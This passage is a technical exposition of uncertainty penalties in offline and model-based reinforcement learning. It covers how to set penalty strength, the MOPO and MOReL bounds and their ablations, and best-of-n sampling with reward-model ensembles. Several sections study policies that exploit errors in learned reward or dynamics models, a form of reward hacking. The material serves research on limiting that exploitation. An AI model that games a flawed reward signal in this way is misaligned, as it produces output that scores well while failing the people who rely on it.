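The theory also has gaps. The convergence proof multiplies only the immediate reward by the factor, while the agent applies it to the estimated return. The factor lowers an estimate only if the estimate is positive, and step costs can make it negative. The ablations remove each source of uncertainty and the discounting itself, but they don't replace the factor with a subtraction, so they don't show that shrinking works better than the ordinary penalty.

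### Penalising each reward or the estimated value

In a task with many steps, the same penalty can have very different effects depending on where it applies. A charge of 0.1 on every reward, with γ = 0.99, lowers the return by

$$0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10$$

Subtracting 0.1 from an action's estimated return lowers that return by 0.1, while subtracting 0.1 from the reward at every step lowers the return by 0.1 per step, before discounting. A penalty weight λ that works for one method can therefore be a hundred times too large or too small for the other. The two methods are the same for a language model whose whole response counts as one action.

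Ensembles of critics penalise estimated returns. An and colleagues extended Soft Actor-Critic from two critics to $N$, used the lowest of their estimates, and called the algorithm SAC-N. The resulting penalty was larger for random actions than for actions like those in the dataset, as it should be. With enough critics, SAC-N outperformed the leading earlier method for offline reinforcement learning on a range of tasks.

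On one dataset for the Hopper robot, SAC-N needed 500 critics because their estimates all responded to changes in the action in nearly the same way. In some directions, the agent could move away from the actions in the data without causing much disagreement among the critics. The Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC) adds a training term that makes the critics respond differently to changes in the action, and it needed as few as a tenth as many critics.

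SAC-N and EDAC, however, subtract the penalty more than once. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SAC-N as using the lowest estimate both to train the policy and to compute the targets from which the critics learn. Each target is the immediate reward plus the discounted lowest estimate for the next state, so penalties on later states also lower the estimates for earlier ones. If the lowest estimate is always 0.1 below the mean and the discount factor is 0.99, the targets lower the mean estimate by 9.9 in the long run, and taking the minimum again when training the policy brings the total to 10. A penalty on value acts only once if the algorithm leaves it out of the targets and applies it when choosing actions.

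Whether penalties should add up over time depends on how the errors at different steps are related. Suppose that each reward has an error with standard deviation 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the model makes the same error at every step, the return has a standard deviation of 10, and a penalty of 0.1 per step is right for λ = 1. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, so the standard deviation of the return is only about 0.7 and the same penalty is about fourteen times too large. One way to handle both cases is to have each ensemble member estimate the whole return separately and then measure how much the estimates disagree, which accounts for errors that cancel. The critics in SAC-N don't do this, because they all learn from the same targets.

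## Setting the strength of the penalty

After choosing the form of the penalty, the developer has to set its strength, λ. The agent keeps exploiting the model's errors if λ is too small, and avoids everything unfamiliar, including good behaviour, if λ is too large. Theory gives only a rough idea of the right value, so developers usually search for it by experiment.

### A tuning procedure

The search is easier if reward and uncertainty are on a common scale. One way is to subtract the mean from each and divide by its standard deviation, with both statistics estimated on a separate set of ordinary responses or recorded actions. At λ = 1, one standard deviation of uncertainty then cancels one standard deviation of reward. For a language model, it is better to measure the standard deviations among responses to the same prompt, because only those responses are alternatives to each other. Suppose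 that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 over all responses but only 0.2 within a prompt, while reward has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the overall figures were used with λ = 1, one within-prompt standard deviation of uncertainty would cancel only 0.2 standard deviations of reward.

The developer next trains a policy at each of several strengths λ, such as 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Best-of-n sampling needs no retraining, since the developer can rescore the same responses at every λ. The developer then plots three averages for each policy against λ: the estimated reward before the penalty, the uncertainty, and the true reward. The true reward must come from a source not used in training, such as new human judgements, a gold reward model, answers that a program can check, or trials in the real environment.

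The first two curves should fall as λ rises. Let $R$ be a policy's estimated return and $U$ its total uncertainty. Suppose that policy A maximises $R - \lambda_1 U$ and policy B maximises $R - \lambda_2 U$, where $\lambda_2$ is larger. Then

$$R_A - \lambda_1 U_A \ge R_B - \lambda_1 U_B \quad\text{and}\quad R_B - \lambda_2 U_B \ge R_A - \lambda_2 U_A$$

Adding these inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(U_A-U_B)\ge 0$, so B's uncertainty is no higher than A's. By the first inequality, B's estimated return is no higher either. If either quantity clearly rises with λ, training has probably not converged. The true reward usually rises and then falls as λ increases, and the best λ is where it peaks.

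Tracking uncertainty during training also helps. Coste and colleagues tracked it for PPO with reward models trained on data with 25% of the labels wrong. When the policy maximised the ensemble's mean, the variance among members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a variance penalty at λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. A steep rise suggests that the policy is moving towards outputs on which the reward models are unreliable and that λ may be too small.

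### What happens at each end of the range

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) ran such a sweep for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in *Offline Robotic World Model*. They trained a dynamics model with five prediction heads on recordings of an expert walking policy, and measured uncertainty as the variance between the heads' predictions. They then trained new policies inside the model with PPO and tested them on the true dynamics.

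With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards inside the model but failed on the true dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2.0 or above, it stood still or made small, ineffective movements. At λ = 1.0, the reward inside the model rose steadily, uncertainty stayed under control, and the robot walked well. Because 0.5 and 2.0 differ only by a factor of four, a sweep that multiplied λ by ten at each step could have missed the useful range.

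The effect of a very strong penalty depends on how it measures uncertainty. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) considers a penalty based on how likely a state and action are under the recorded data. It notes that a penalty of zero gives ordinary planning in a learned model, while an infinite one makes the agent ignore reward and stay close to the data. If an expert produced the data, the agent then imitates the expert. Li and colleagues also had expert data, but their robot stood still, probably because their penalty favours behaviour that the heads agree about, and a motionless robot is easier to predict than a walking one.

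Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, repeated the sweep with their own dynamics models for the same robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward inside the model but visited more uncertain states. A larger λ lowered this imagined reward and brought it closer to the reward on simulated dynamics. This held for two dynamics models trained in different ways.

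A narrow gap between estimated and true reward is not enough reason to choose a large λ, though. A robot that stands still may have almost no gap, because the model correctly predicts that it will earn very little. Judging the policy requires the true reward, since the gap only indicates how far to trust the estimate.

Setting the penalty too high can reduce performance much more than setting it too low. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates for four values of a penalty coefficient. Its penalties don't measure ensemble disagreement, so the values don't carry over to uncertainty penalties, but the way success varies with the coefficient is still informative.

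| Task | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through a large maze | 94% | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Manipulate objects in a scene | 72% | 93% | 10% | 6% |
| Solve a button puzzle | 60% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Reducing the coefficient from 2.5 to 1 lowered the average success rate by at most 34 percentage points, while raising it to 10 lowered the rate by at least 79. But on a real robot, a policy that falls over can do more damage than one that doesn't move, so a low average success rate is not the only concern.

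### A penalty based on prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a full range of penalty strengths with best-of-n sampling. Their uncertainty estimate needs only one reward model. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The predictor is less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of response than on familiar ones, so they use the squared distance between its output and the actual features as the uncertainty $u$. Exploration methods add the same kind of error to the reward as a bonus for novelty, whereas Yu and colleagues subtract it.

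They trained the predictor on a 3-billion-parameter language model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. This required no labels. They then drew up to 512 answers to each test problem, standardised the reward and the uncertainty, and returned the answer with the best combined score.

The paper gives that score as $r - \lambda u$, but this formula doesn't match the reported results. In the results, λ = 1 means that the penalty acts alone, whereas the formula would still give the reward full weight. The experiments appear to have used a weighted average, with $w$ as the weight on the penalty:

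$$(1-w)\,r - w\,u$$

Dividing by $1-w$ leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the usual form with $\lambda = w/(1-w)$. The second column of the table lists these values of $\lambda$. The last column is for features from a random network instead of the reward model.

| Weight $w$ | Equivalent λ | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 | n = 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
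| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | penalty alone | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The distinction matters to anyone copying the setting, because using 0.8 as λ in $r - \lambda u$ would give a weight of only 0.44, where accuracy at 512 samples is probably about 77%. The paper's appendix also gives two values for the strength, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in its list of settings.

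Yu and colleagues conclude that the method does not need careful tuning. That seems fair for this task, since every λ from 1.5 upwards gives nearly the same accuracy. The choice matters more when there is more optimisation. The best weight beats no penalty by 9.8 points at 512 samples, but by only 3.2 when each weight uses its own best number of samples. A developer should therefore tune λ with as much optimisation as the final system will use.

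The features also matter. With random features, the penalty recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, however strong it was. Predictors with the reward model's full architecture reproduced its features about twice as closely as simpler predictors did, but led to slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that they also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses too well, which hides the novelty the penalty is meant to detect.

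In their simplified model, the true reward depends on a few familiar features, while the reward model also responds to unfamiliar ones that don't matter. Let $g$ be the largest gain in estimated reward that a response can get per unit of unfamiliar features. If $u$ measures the amount of those features accurately, then adding them can't raise the penalised reward when λ ≥ $g$. The bound on the remaining loss doesn't grow with the number of samples, but it is proportional to λ, so the smallest λ that removes the incentive to add unfamiliar features gives the lowest bound. Nobody knows $g$ for a real reward model, so a sweep is still necessary.

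### When the penalty beats the reward

Without retraining the predictor, Yu and colleagues also applied the method to MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, and to BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult and mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy at 512 samples, and its GSM8K figures differ slightly from those in the sweep.

| | Reward model alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
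|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, choosing responses by the penalty alone, without the reward model's score, gave the highest accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, this method was right 22.1% of the time, which is better than random choice. A random response must have been right at most about 17% of the time, because all three methods return the same random response when there is only one sample, and the reward model's best accuracy at any number of samples was 17.3%. This result is odd if $u$ measures only how large the reward model's errors are, since choosing the response with the lowest $u$ would then be no better than choosing at random.

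A low $u$ is itself a sign of a correct answer, so the penalty partly acts as a second reward model. Format is one reason, since the GSM8K prompt asks for the final number on a marked line. In one of the paper's examples, a borrower owes $100 plus 2% interest a month for three months. A long answer that wrongly treats the rate as annual, arrives at $105 and leaves out the marked line gets a high reward. A shorter answer that correctly gives $106 in the required format gets a lower reward but also a much lower $u$. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, on easier problems, the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted answers, many of which contain the right number. They compared their method with other sampling rules but not with discarding answers in the wrong format, so it is unclear how much of the gain such a filter would provide.

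The other reason is that the reward model was actively misleading. On BIG-Bench Hard, its accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at 512 samples, so the responses it scored highest were nearly always wrong. Giving it any weight in the combined score can do harm in that case. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to superficial patterns that the reward model had learned to reward, such as long step-by-step explanations.

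If true reward is still rising at the largest λ in a sweep, the reward model probably adds nothing useful on that task, and the developer should repair or replace it. Relying on the penalty alone is a poor long-term solution because it selects typical responses, so it misses unusually good answers and does badly wherever the typical answer is wrong. The BIG-Bench Hard result shows that a weight suited to one kind of prompt may be far from the best for another.

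### The theoretical value and the values in use

The entropic form gave a theoretical strength of λ = 1/(2β) for the variance penalty. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked well for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50. They used 0.5 for best-of-n sampling, and 0.1 or 0.5 for PPO. The theoretical value is therefore 100 to 500 times as large as the values they used for PPO.

Some of this mismatch arises because the variance approximation is inaccurate when β is small. With five ensemble members and β = 0.01, the exact entropic formula gives a reward within 0.016 of the lowest member's score. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five averages 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a variance penalty needs a λ of only about 2.3 for the same reduction. This λ is still larger than 0.5 but no longer implausibly large, and Coste and colleagues got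 good results from taking the minimum.

The remaining difference could come from using the policy's KL coefficient, $\beta$, for the adversary too. Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary could use $c\beta$ instead, with the developer choosing $c$ according to how much pessimism they want. At $\beta = 0.01$, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 corresponds to $c = 100$.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for poor calibration. If an ensemble's variance is four times the actual squared error, a λ one quarter of the theoretical value corrects the overestimate exactly. But calibration can hardly explain a hundredfold difference here, because the ensemble's standard deviation would have to be ten times the actual error. Ensembles whose models share training data and a pretrained starting point are more likely to underestimate their error.

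A developer with some true rewards for the trained policy's responses can test the calibration of the variance by dividing the average squared error on those responses by the average $u^2$. Multiplying the variance by this ratio corrects its overall size. If the best λ then moves close to the theoretical value, poor calibration caused the gap between them; otherwise, the formula's other assumptions are the more likely cause.

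Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well and suggested that tuning might be unnecessary, but Li and colleagues' robot failed at half and at twice the best value. Two differences between the tasks could explain this. The robot can avoid uncertainty by doing nothing, whereas best-of-n sampling always has to return one of the available responses. Errors and penalties also build up over many steps for the robot, while a language model's response gets a single score.

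### Tuning when the true environment is off limits

Tuning the penalty is harder in offline reinforcement learning, because the purpose is to learn a policy without trying it out. Finding that λ = 1.0 was best for the walking robot required testing several policies on the true dynamics, including some that made the robot fall. A hospital could not compare treatment policies this way.

Many published results nevertheless depend on such tests. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) found in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that papers often report performance after extensive tuning on the target environment without saying how many trials it took. The scores then reflect the amount of tuning as well as the quality of the algorithm, so they are often not comparable. Some papers also use different settings for each task. For example, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline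 Reinforcement Learning* tunes the penalty strength and uncertainty threshold across environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that choosing new values or ranges for each task amounts to proposing a new method for each one.

One proposal for measuring how much a method depends on tuning is to count the trials used to choose a policy. A researcher first trains policies with settings drawn from a range that stays the same for every dataset. A bandit algorithm then chooses among eight of these policies, seeing the return from one episode at a time. After each episode, the researcher reports the true average return of the policy the algorithm would select.

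*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) varied the number of policies that researchers could test on the Hopper robot and found that this budget can change which algorithm looks best. Small budgets also reintroduce the optimiser's curse. If eight policies are equally good and each gets one test episode, the highest return will on average exceed the winner's true mean by about 1.4 standard deviations of a single episode's return. Testing each policy for 100 episodes reduces the overstatement to 0.14 standard deviations, but requires 800 episodes in an environment that offline training is meant to avoid using.

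### Choosing λ from the data alone

Choosing λ by the learned model's predicted return, instead of by a real trial, would always remove the penalty, because the inequalities above show that this return is highest at λ = 0. Using the penalised return doesn't help, since a larger λ can only lower the best penalised return that any policy can achieve. A useful criterion has to detect when a policy is exploiting the model.

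Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method in two stages. They first tune the dynamics model and its ensemble to make the sum of two quantities small:

$$\text{squared error of the ensemble's mean} + \text{variance among its members}$$

When both are scaled by the noise that the model predicts, the average squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction should be about equal to the average variance among its members' predictions. If the members are a fair sample of the plausible models, the truth should be about as far from their mean as a typical member is. A squared error of 9 with a variance of 1 would show that the ensemble is far too confident, and a penalty based on it would be too weak.

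In the second stage, they train a policy for each candidate setting, such as a value of λ, and run it inside models drawn from the ensemble. They choose the setting whose policy has the highest median return across these models. An error that only a few members share has little effect on the median, so a policy gains little by exploiting it.

Fellows and colleagues apply this to existing offline algorithms under the name TOReL. They report that TOReL matched or beat selection by off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. It also did about as well as a bandit algorithm that tuned on the true environment. A companion algorithm, SOReL, predicts the return itself, with an average error less than a quarter that of a standard evaluation method.

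The approach has two weaknesses. It checks the ensemble's error on the recorded data, but the policy may reach situations that the data does not cover. And if most members share an error, the median will not correct it, so the method will still tend to select a small λ. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are biased when the data has poor coverage, though they expect the ensemble's variance to rise as a sign of the problem. They tested SOReL on datasets they had collected to have broad coverage, which favours the method.

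A simpler criterion is the critic's average estimated value at the end of training. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) used it to select policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops. Across policies trained with different settings, the paper found a rank correlation of 0.67 between this estimate and performance. The estimate separated good policies from bad ones, but at that correlation it could still make many mistakes in ranking the good ones. It is especially risky for choosing λ, because a critic trained on penalised rewards gives lower values when λ is larger, even if the policy is better.

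### Adjusting λ during training

Instead of fixing λ, a developer can fix the average uncertainty that the policy may have and let λ adjust. After each round of training, the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar u - u_{\text{target}})\right)$$

where $\bar u$ is the policy's current average uncertainty and $\eta$ is a small step size. The penalty grows while the policy is too uncertain and shrinks when it is more cautious than necessary. This is the standard way to enforce a limit in constrained optimisation. Its advantage is that the target doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, so doubling all the rewards would make λ settle at twice the value without any retuning.

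The developer still has to choose the target. The average uncertainty on held-out recorded data is a reasonable starting point and requires no trials. But it holds the policy to about the same uncertainty as the data, which may be too strict if a poor policy produced the data. A single λ for the whole task also can't penalise uncertainty more heavily in some states than in others.

Zymla and colleagues similarly take a threshold from the training run, but they use it to train the dynamics model rather than the policy. After a short warm-up, they record how uncertain the model is when predicting two steps ahead. They then cut off each longer prediction once its uncertainty passes that level, but never before four steps. Predictions get longer as the model improves. The model matched the accuracy of one trained on fixed 32-step predictions with 72% fewer prediction steps. Replaying the same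 schedule of lengths without checking uncertainty worked equally well, so the benefit came from the schedule, and the uncertainty estimate helped find it without manual tuning.

If the agent can act in the true environment, it can use real returns to adjust λ, as Tactical Optimism and Pessimism does. An offline agent has no such returns, so an adaptive rule has to rely on the uncertainty estimate. If the estimate is too low in the places the policy exploits, the rule will reduce λ when the policy needs a stronger penalty.

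## Training inside a penalised dynamics model

The walking robot that needed a penalty strength near 1 was trained entirely inside a learned dynamics model. The best-known algorithm of this kind is model-based offline policy optimisation (MOPO; Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). It subtracts uncertainty from every simulated reward, and the paper proves that, under certain conditions, the penalised return never exceeds the true return. The algorithm as implemented doesn't meet those conditions, and later experiments suggest that its penalty helps partly for a reason the proof doesn't cover.

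### How MOPO trains a policy

MOPO starts from a fixed dataset of transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Training has four stages.

1. Fit an ensemble. Seven networks learn to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. Each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number it predicts. MOPO generates its imagined experience with the five networks that do best on 1,000 held-out transitions.
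2. Imagine a short trajectory. MOPO picks a real state from the dataset, the current policy chooses an action, and one of the five networks, chosen at random, supplies the next state and reward. The same thing happens from each predicted state, usually for one or five steps in all.
3. Subtract $\lambda u$ from each predicted reward and store the step.
4. Train the policy with Soft Actor-Critic on batches that contain 95% imagined steps and 5% recorded ones. Then return to stage 2 with the improved policy.

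The networks don't change after the first stage. Most trajectories are short because each prediction becomes the input to the next, so errors can build up. Starting from recorded states partly makes up for the short length, since a five-step trajectory can begin in the middle of a long recorded walk.

Without the penalty, this method is nearly the same as model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an earlier algorithm designed for agents that keep collecting real data.

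### Why the penalised return can be a lower bound

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return inside the model. Assume for now that the model has the correct reward function. The proof first compares the two returns one step at a time.

Imagine running the policy in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on, and call the expected return $W_j$. Then $W_0$ is the true return, and $W_j$ approaches the model's return as $j$ grows. The difference between them is a sum in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

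$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (W_{j+1} - W_j)$$

$W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition. Both follow the model up to step $j$, and both follow the real environment after the next state $s'$. Only the source of $s'$ is different. If $V(s')$ is the policy's true expected return from $s'$ onwards, the effect of that one transition is

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{model}}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{real}}[V(s')]$$

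discounted by $\gamma^{j+1}$. Adding up the steps gives the telescoping lemma:

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The lemma expresses the effect of compounding errors as a sum of one-step errors. It evaluates those errors at the states the policy visits inside the model, which are the ones the algorithm can observe.

Nobody knows $G$, because it depends on the true value function $V$, but it has a simple bound. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. The total variation distance $D(s,a)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event. Two averages of $V$ can differ by at most the range of $V$ times this distance, so

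$$\gamma\,|G(s,a)| \le \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,D(s,a)$$

Now set $\lambda = \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ and suppose that $u(s,a)$ is at least $D(s,a)$ everywhere. Subtracting $\lambda u$ at each step removes at least as much as the model's errors could have added. The penalised return $\tilde J(\pi)$ is therefore no higher than the true return. (Yu and colleagues use the same $\lambda$ when rewards can be as low as $-R$. The range of $V$ then doubles, and by their definition of total variation $\lambda$ should double too.)

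The rest repeats the argument for the bandit with fixed data. Let $U(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's imagined path, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi)$$

If $\pi$ is the policy that collected the data, $U(\pi)$ should be small, so MOPO should do at least nearly as well as that policy. If $\pi$ is the best policy, the loss is small as long as the model is accurate along that policy's path, even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

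### Where the algorithm departs from the proof

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a common discount factor for simulated robots, the theory sets $\lambda$ to 99. If the model gets the probability of some event wrong by two percentage points, the total variation distance is at least 0.02 and the penalty is at least 1.98, more than any reward the agent could receive. With an error of 0.02 at every step, even a policy that always earned the maximum reward would have a penalised return of $(1-1.98)/0.01 = -98$. Its true return is 100 and no policy's return can be below 0, so the bound is valid but useless. An error of 0.001 at every step still allows a loss of $2\lambda U = 19.8$, about a fifth of the highest possible return.

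The theoretical penalty is even less useful on the simulated robots that researchers usually test. Benechehab and colleagues point out that these simulators are deterministic, so each state and action lead to exactly one next state. MOPO's networks predict a normal distribution, which gives zero probability to any single exact state. The total variation distance is therefore 1, the maximum, however close the prediction is. The penalty would be 99 at every step, and a uniform penalty can't steer the agent away from the model's mistakes.

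Yu and colleagues also derive a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which in a deterministic environment with a deterministic model is the distance between the predicted and the true next state. This version appropriately gives small prediction errors small penalties. But it requires a known limit on how sharply the true value can change as the state changes, and they concede that this is generally impossible to verify. For a walking robot, the value can change sharply because a small change in posture can decide whether it falls.

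The algorithm uses neither distance. Its uncertainty estimate is

$$u(s,a) = \max_i \lVert \sigma_i(s,a) \rVert$$

where $\sigma_i$ lists the standard deviations that network $i$ predicts, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. This formula never compares one network's prediction with another's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, but MOPO itself takes the largest spread that any single network predicts.

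That spread carries some information about the model's error, but it doesn't bound the error, because it can be small where the prediction is badly wrong. Yu and colleagues say that the estimate lacks theoretical guarantees and that they use it because it works.

They also treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. Its values for the standard benchmark range from 0.5 to 5. Most were chosen by training with one or five imagined steps and a $\lambda$ of 1 or 5, then keeping the combination with the best final performance on each dataset. These values aren't directly comparable with 99, because this $u$ measures the spread in predicted states and rewards instead of a difference in probabilities. With both $u$ and $\lambda$ replaced, the inequality that made the penalised return a lower bound no longer applies.

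### What the penalty added

The usual test for offline algorithms is D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets. Yu and colleagues used its data for the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, each of which has four datasets. The "random" data comes from an untrained policy and the "medium" data from a half-trained one. The "mixed" data contains everything recorded while training a policy partway, and the "medium-expert" data combines the medium data with recordings of a fully trained policy. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

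MOPO averaged a score of 36.7 across the 12 datasets. MBPO, which has no penalty, averaged 23.5, slightly less than the 25.1 of a policy that imitated the data. MOPO beat MBPO on every dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and imitation 111.9. When the data contains expert behaviour, copying it can work much better than training in an imperfect model.

Yu and colleagues designed two further tasks that an agent can't do well by staying close to the data. In the first, the recordings show HalfCheetah running, but the new reward is for jumping as well. In the second, the recordings show Ant, a four-legged robot, running straight ahead, but the new reward is for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO earned 4,017 on the jumping task, while the best recorded trajectory would have earned 1,809. On the angled run, MOPO used imagined trajectories of 25 steps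 and earned 2,531, while the best recorded trajectory would have earned 2,312.

An ablation, which removes or replaces one part of an algorithm, gives the most direct evidence about the penalty. The figures are mean returns and standard deviations over six runs.

| Task | MOPO's penalty | Ensemble disagreement as penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed data | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,449 ± 115 | 6,409 ± 429 |
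| Walker2d, mixed data | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,924 ± 752 | 1,421 ± 359 |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | 3,577 ± 461 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Ant, 30 degrees | 2,531 ± 137 | 2,256 ± 288 | 19 ± 49 |

On HalfCheetah's mixed data, the penalty made the results more consistent but no better on average. On Walker2d, it seems to have helped, though the runs varied widely. The penalty had a large effect on the tasks that required new behaviour. The Ant result is clear, because MBPO also scored almost nothing there. The jumping result is harder to trust, because MBPO scored 2,971 there without a penalty, a difference of almost 4,000 between two nearly identical algorithms.

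Yu and colleagues also tried penalising the model's actual prediction error, which they could compute for two of the tasks. This raised the return on HalfCheetah's mixed data to 6,984, but the return for jumping was 3,819, a little below MOPO's. A perfect estimate of the error in the next state would therefore not have helped much with jumping. One reason may be that, by the telescoping lemma, an error matters only through its effect on value, so even a large error needs no penalty if it doesn't affect value.

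The penalty doesn't enable an agent to generalise arbitrarily far beyond its data. When the target angle for Ant rose to 45 degrees, MOPO's return was 2,571, below the best recorded trajectory's 3,169. At 60 degrees its return was 841, against 1,954 for the best trajectory, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

### MOReL in practice

MOReL, which appeared the same year, ends a simulated episode once uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues see one advantage in their softer penalty, which is that a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to states where uncertainty is low.

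The bound given earlier limits how far MOReL's penalised return can exceed the true one. Kidambi and colleagues also bound how far it can fall below. That bound has an extra term,

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the policy takes in the real environment before it first reaches an unknown state-action pair. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that reaches one after 10 steps may lose up to 181 in the penalised model, while one that reaches it after 500 steps may lose only 1.3. Ending an episode therefore costs little if good behaviour stays in known territory for a long time. They also prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can improve on MOReL's guarantee by much.

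The experiments used four dynamics models and trained the policy with the natural policy gradient, which makes small, scaled changes to the policy. Without the threshold, training in the learned model at first gave results comparable to earlier offline methods, but after a few hundred updates performance fell sharply on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. With the threshold, performance improved almost steadily, and the penalised return never rose much above the true return.

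The threshold could not make up for poor data. With data from a half-trained policy, MOReL scored 3,642 on Hopper and 3,663 on Ant. With the same amount of data from a random policy, it scored 2,354 on Hopper and 1,001 on Ant.

MOReL averaged 64.4 on D4RL and MOPO averaged 36.7, but the comparison is unfair to MOPO because MOReL's score comes from a later version of the benchmark, whose data was collected with better policies.

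### Which estimates and settings work best

MOPO and MOReL use different uncertainty estimates and different forms of penalty, so their scores can't show which estimate is better. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared the estimates directly with the model's true error.

They tested the uncertainty estimates in the situations where a penalty has to work. They first trained policies inside the model without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then recorded the states and actions of these policies inside the model, loaded each state-action pair into the real simulator, and measured how far the model's predicted next state was from the actual one. The table gives the rank correlation between each uncertainty estimate and this error.

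| Estimate | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between means (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the pooled prediction | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the log-probabilities that members give a next state | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence between one member and the rest | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first three perform similarly, with the pooled standard deviation slightly ahead. The last two are nearly useless on HalfCheetah. The first three also track error more closely than the reward-model ensembles that Gleave and Irving tested, where the correlation never exceeded 0.36, though the two studies measured different kinds of error.

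When Lu and colleagues tested the pooled standard deviation on HalfCheetah, the correlation was 0.82 on other recorded datasets for the same robot but 0.61 on the trajectories of policies that had exploited the model. The estimate was therefore less reliable on the behaviour that the penalty is most needed for. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.79 in both tests.

Large errors also came in bursts. A trajectory could pass through a badly predicted step and return to states where the model was accurate, so error didn't simply grow with distance from the data. Lu and colleagues tested how well each estimate picked out the worst 10% of steps. When $u$ was the pooled standard deviation, it was higher for a step with an unusually large prediction error than for an ordinary step 90% of the time. For steps unusually far from the recorded data, the figure was 79%.

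A penalty on model uncertainty therefore lets the agent use unfamiliar states where the model still predicts well, which a rule to stay near the data would not. This may be why MOPO could learn to jump from recordings of running. However, $u$ can also be low far from anything in the dataset, so a low value does not prove that an action is close to one somebody has tried.

These findings led Lu and colleagues to settings very different from MOPO's. If errors come in bursts and the penalty detects them, long imagined trajectories should be safe and give the policy more varied training data. They fixed the trajectory length at 20 steps, used the pooled standard deviation as the penalty, and adjusted $\lambda$ automatically towards a fixed target. This single configuration averaged 49.0 on D4RL, compared with 34.2 for their own runs of MOPO with its published settings.

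They then searched for the best configuration for each dataset separately, which raised the average to 65.2. Nine of the 12 best configurations used trajectories of 12 steps or more, and some used over 40. On Hopper's medium data, the best configuration used 42 steps and a $\lambda$ of 37, and raised the score from 17.3 to 69.3. Much of MOPO's weakness therefore came from its settings, but the 49.0 average is a better guide to what a developer could expect without tuning for each task.

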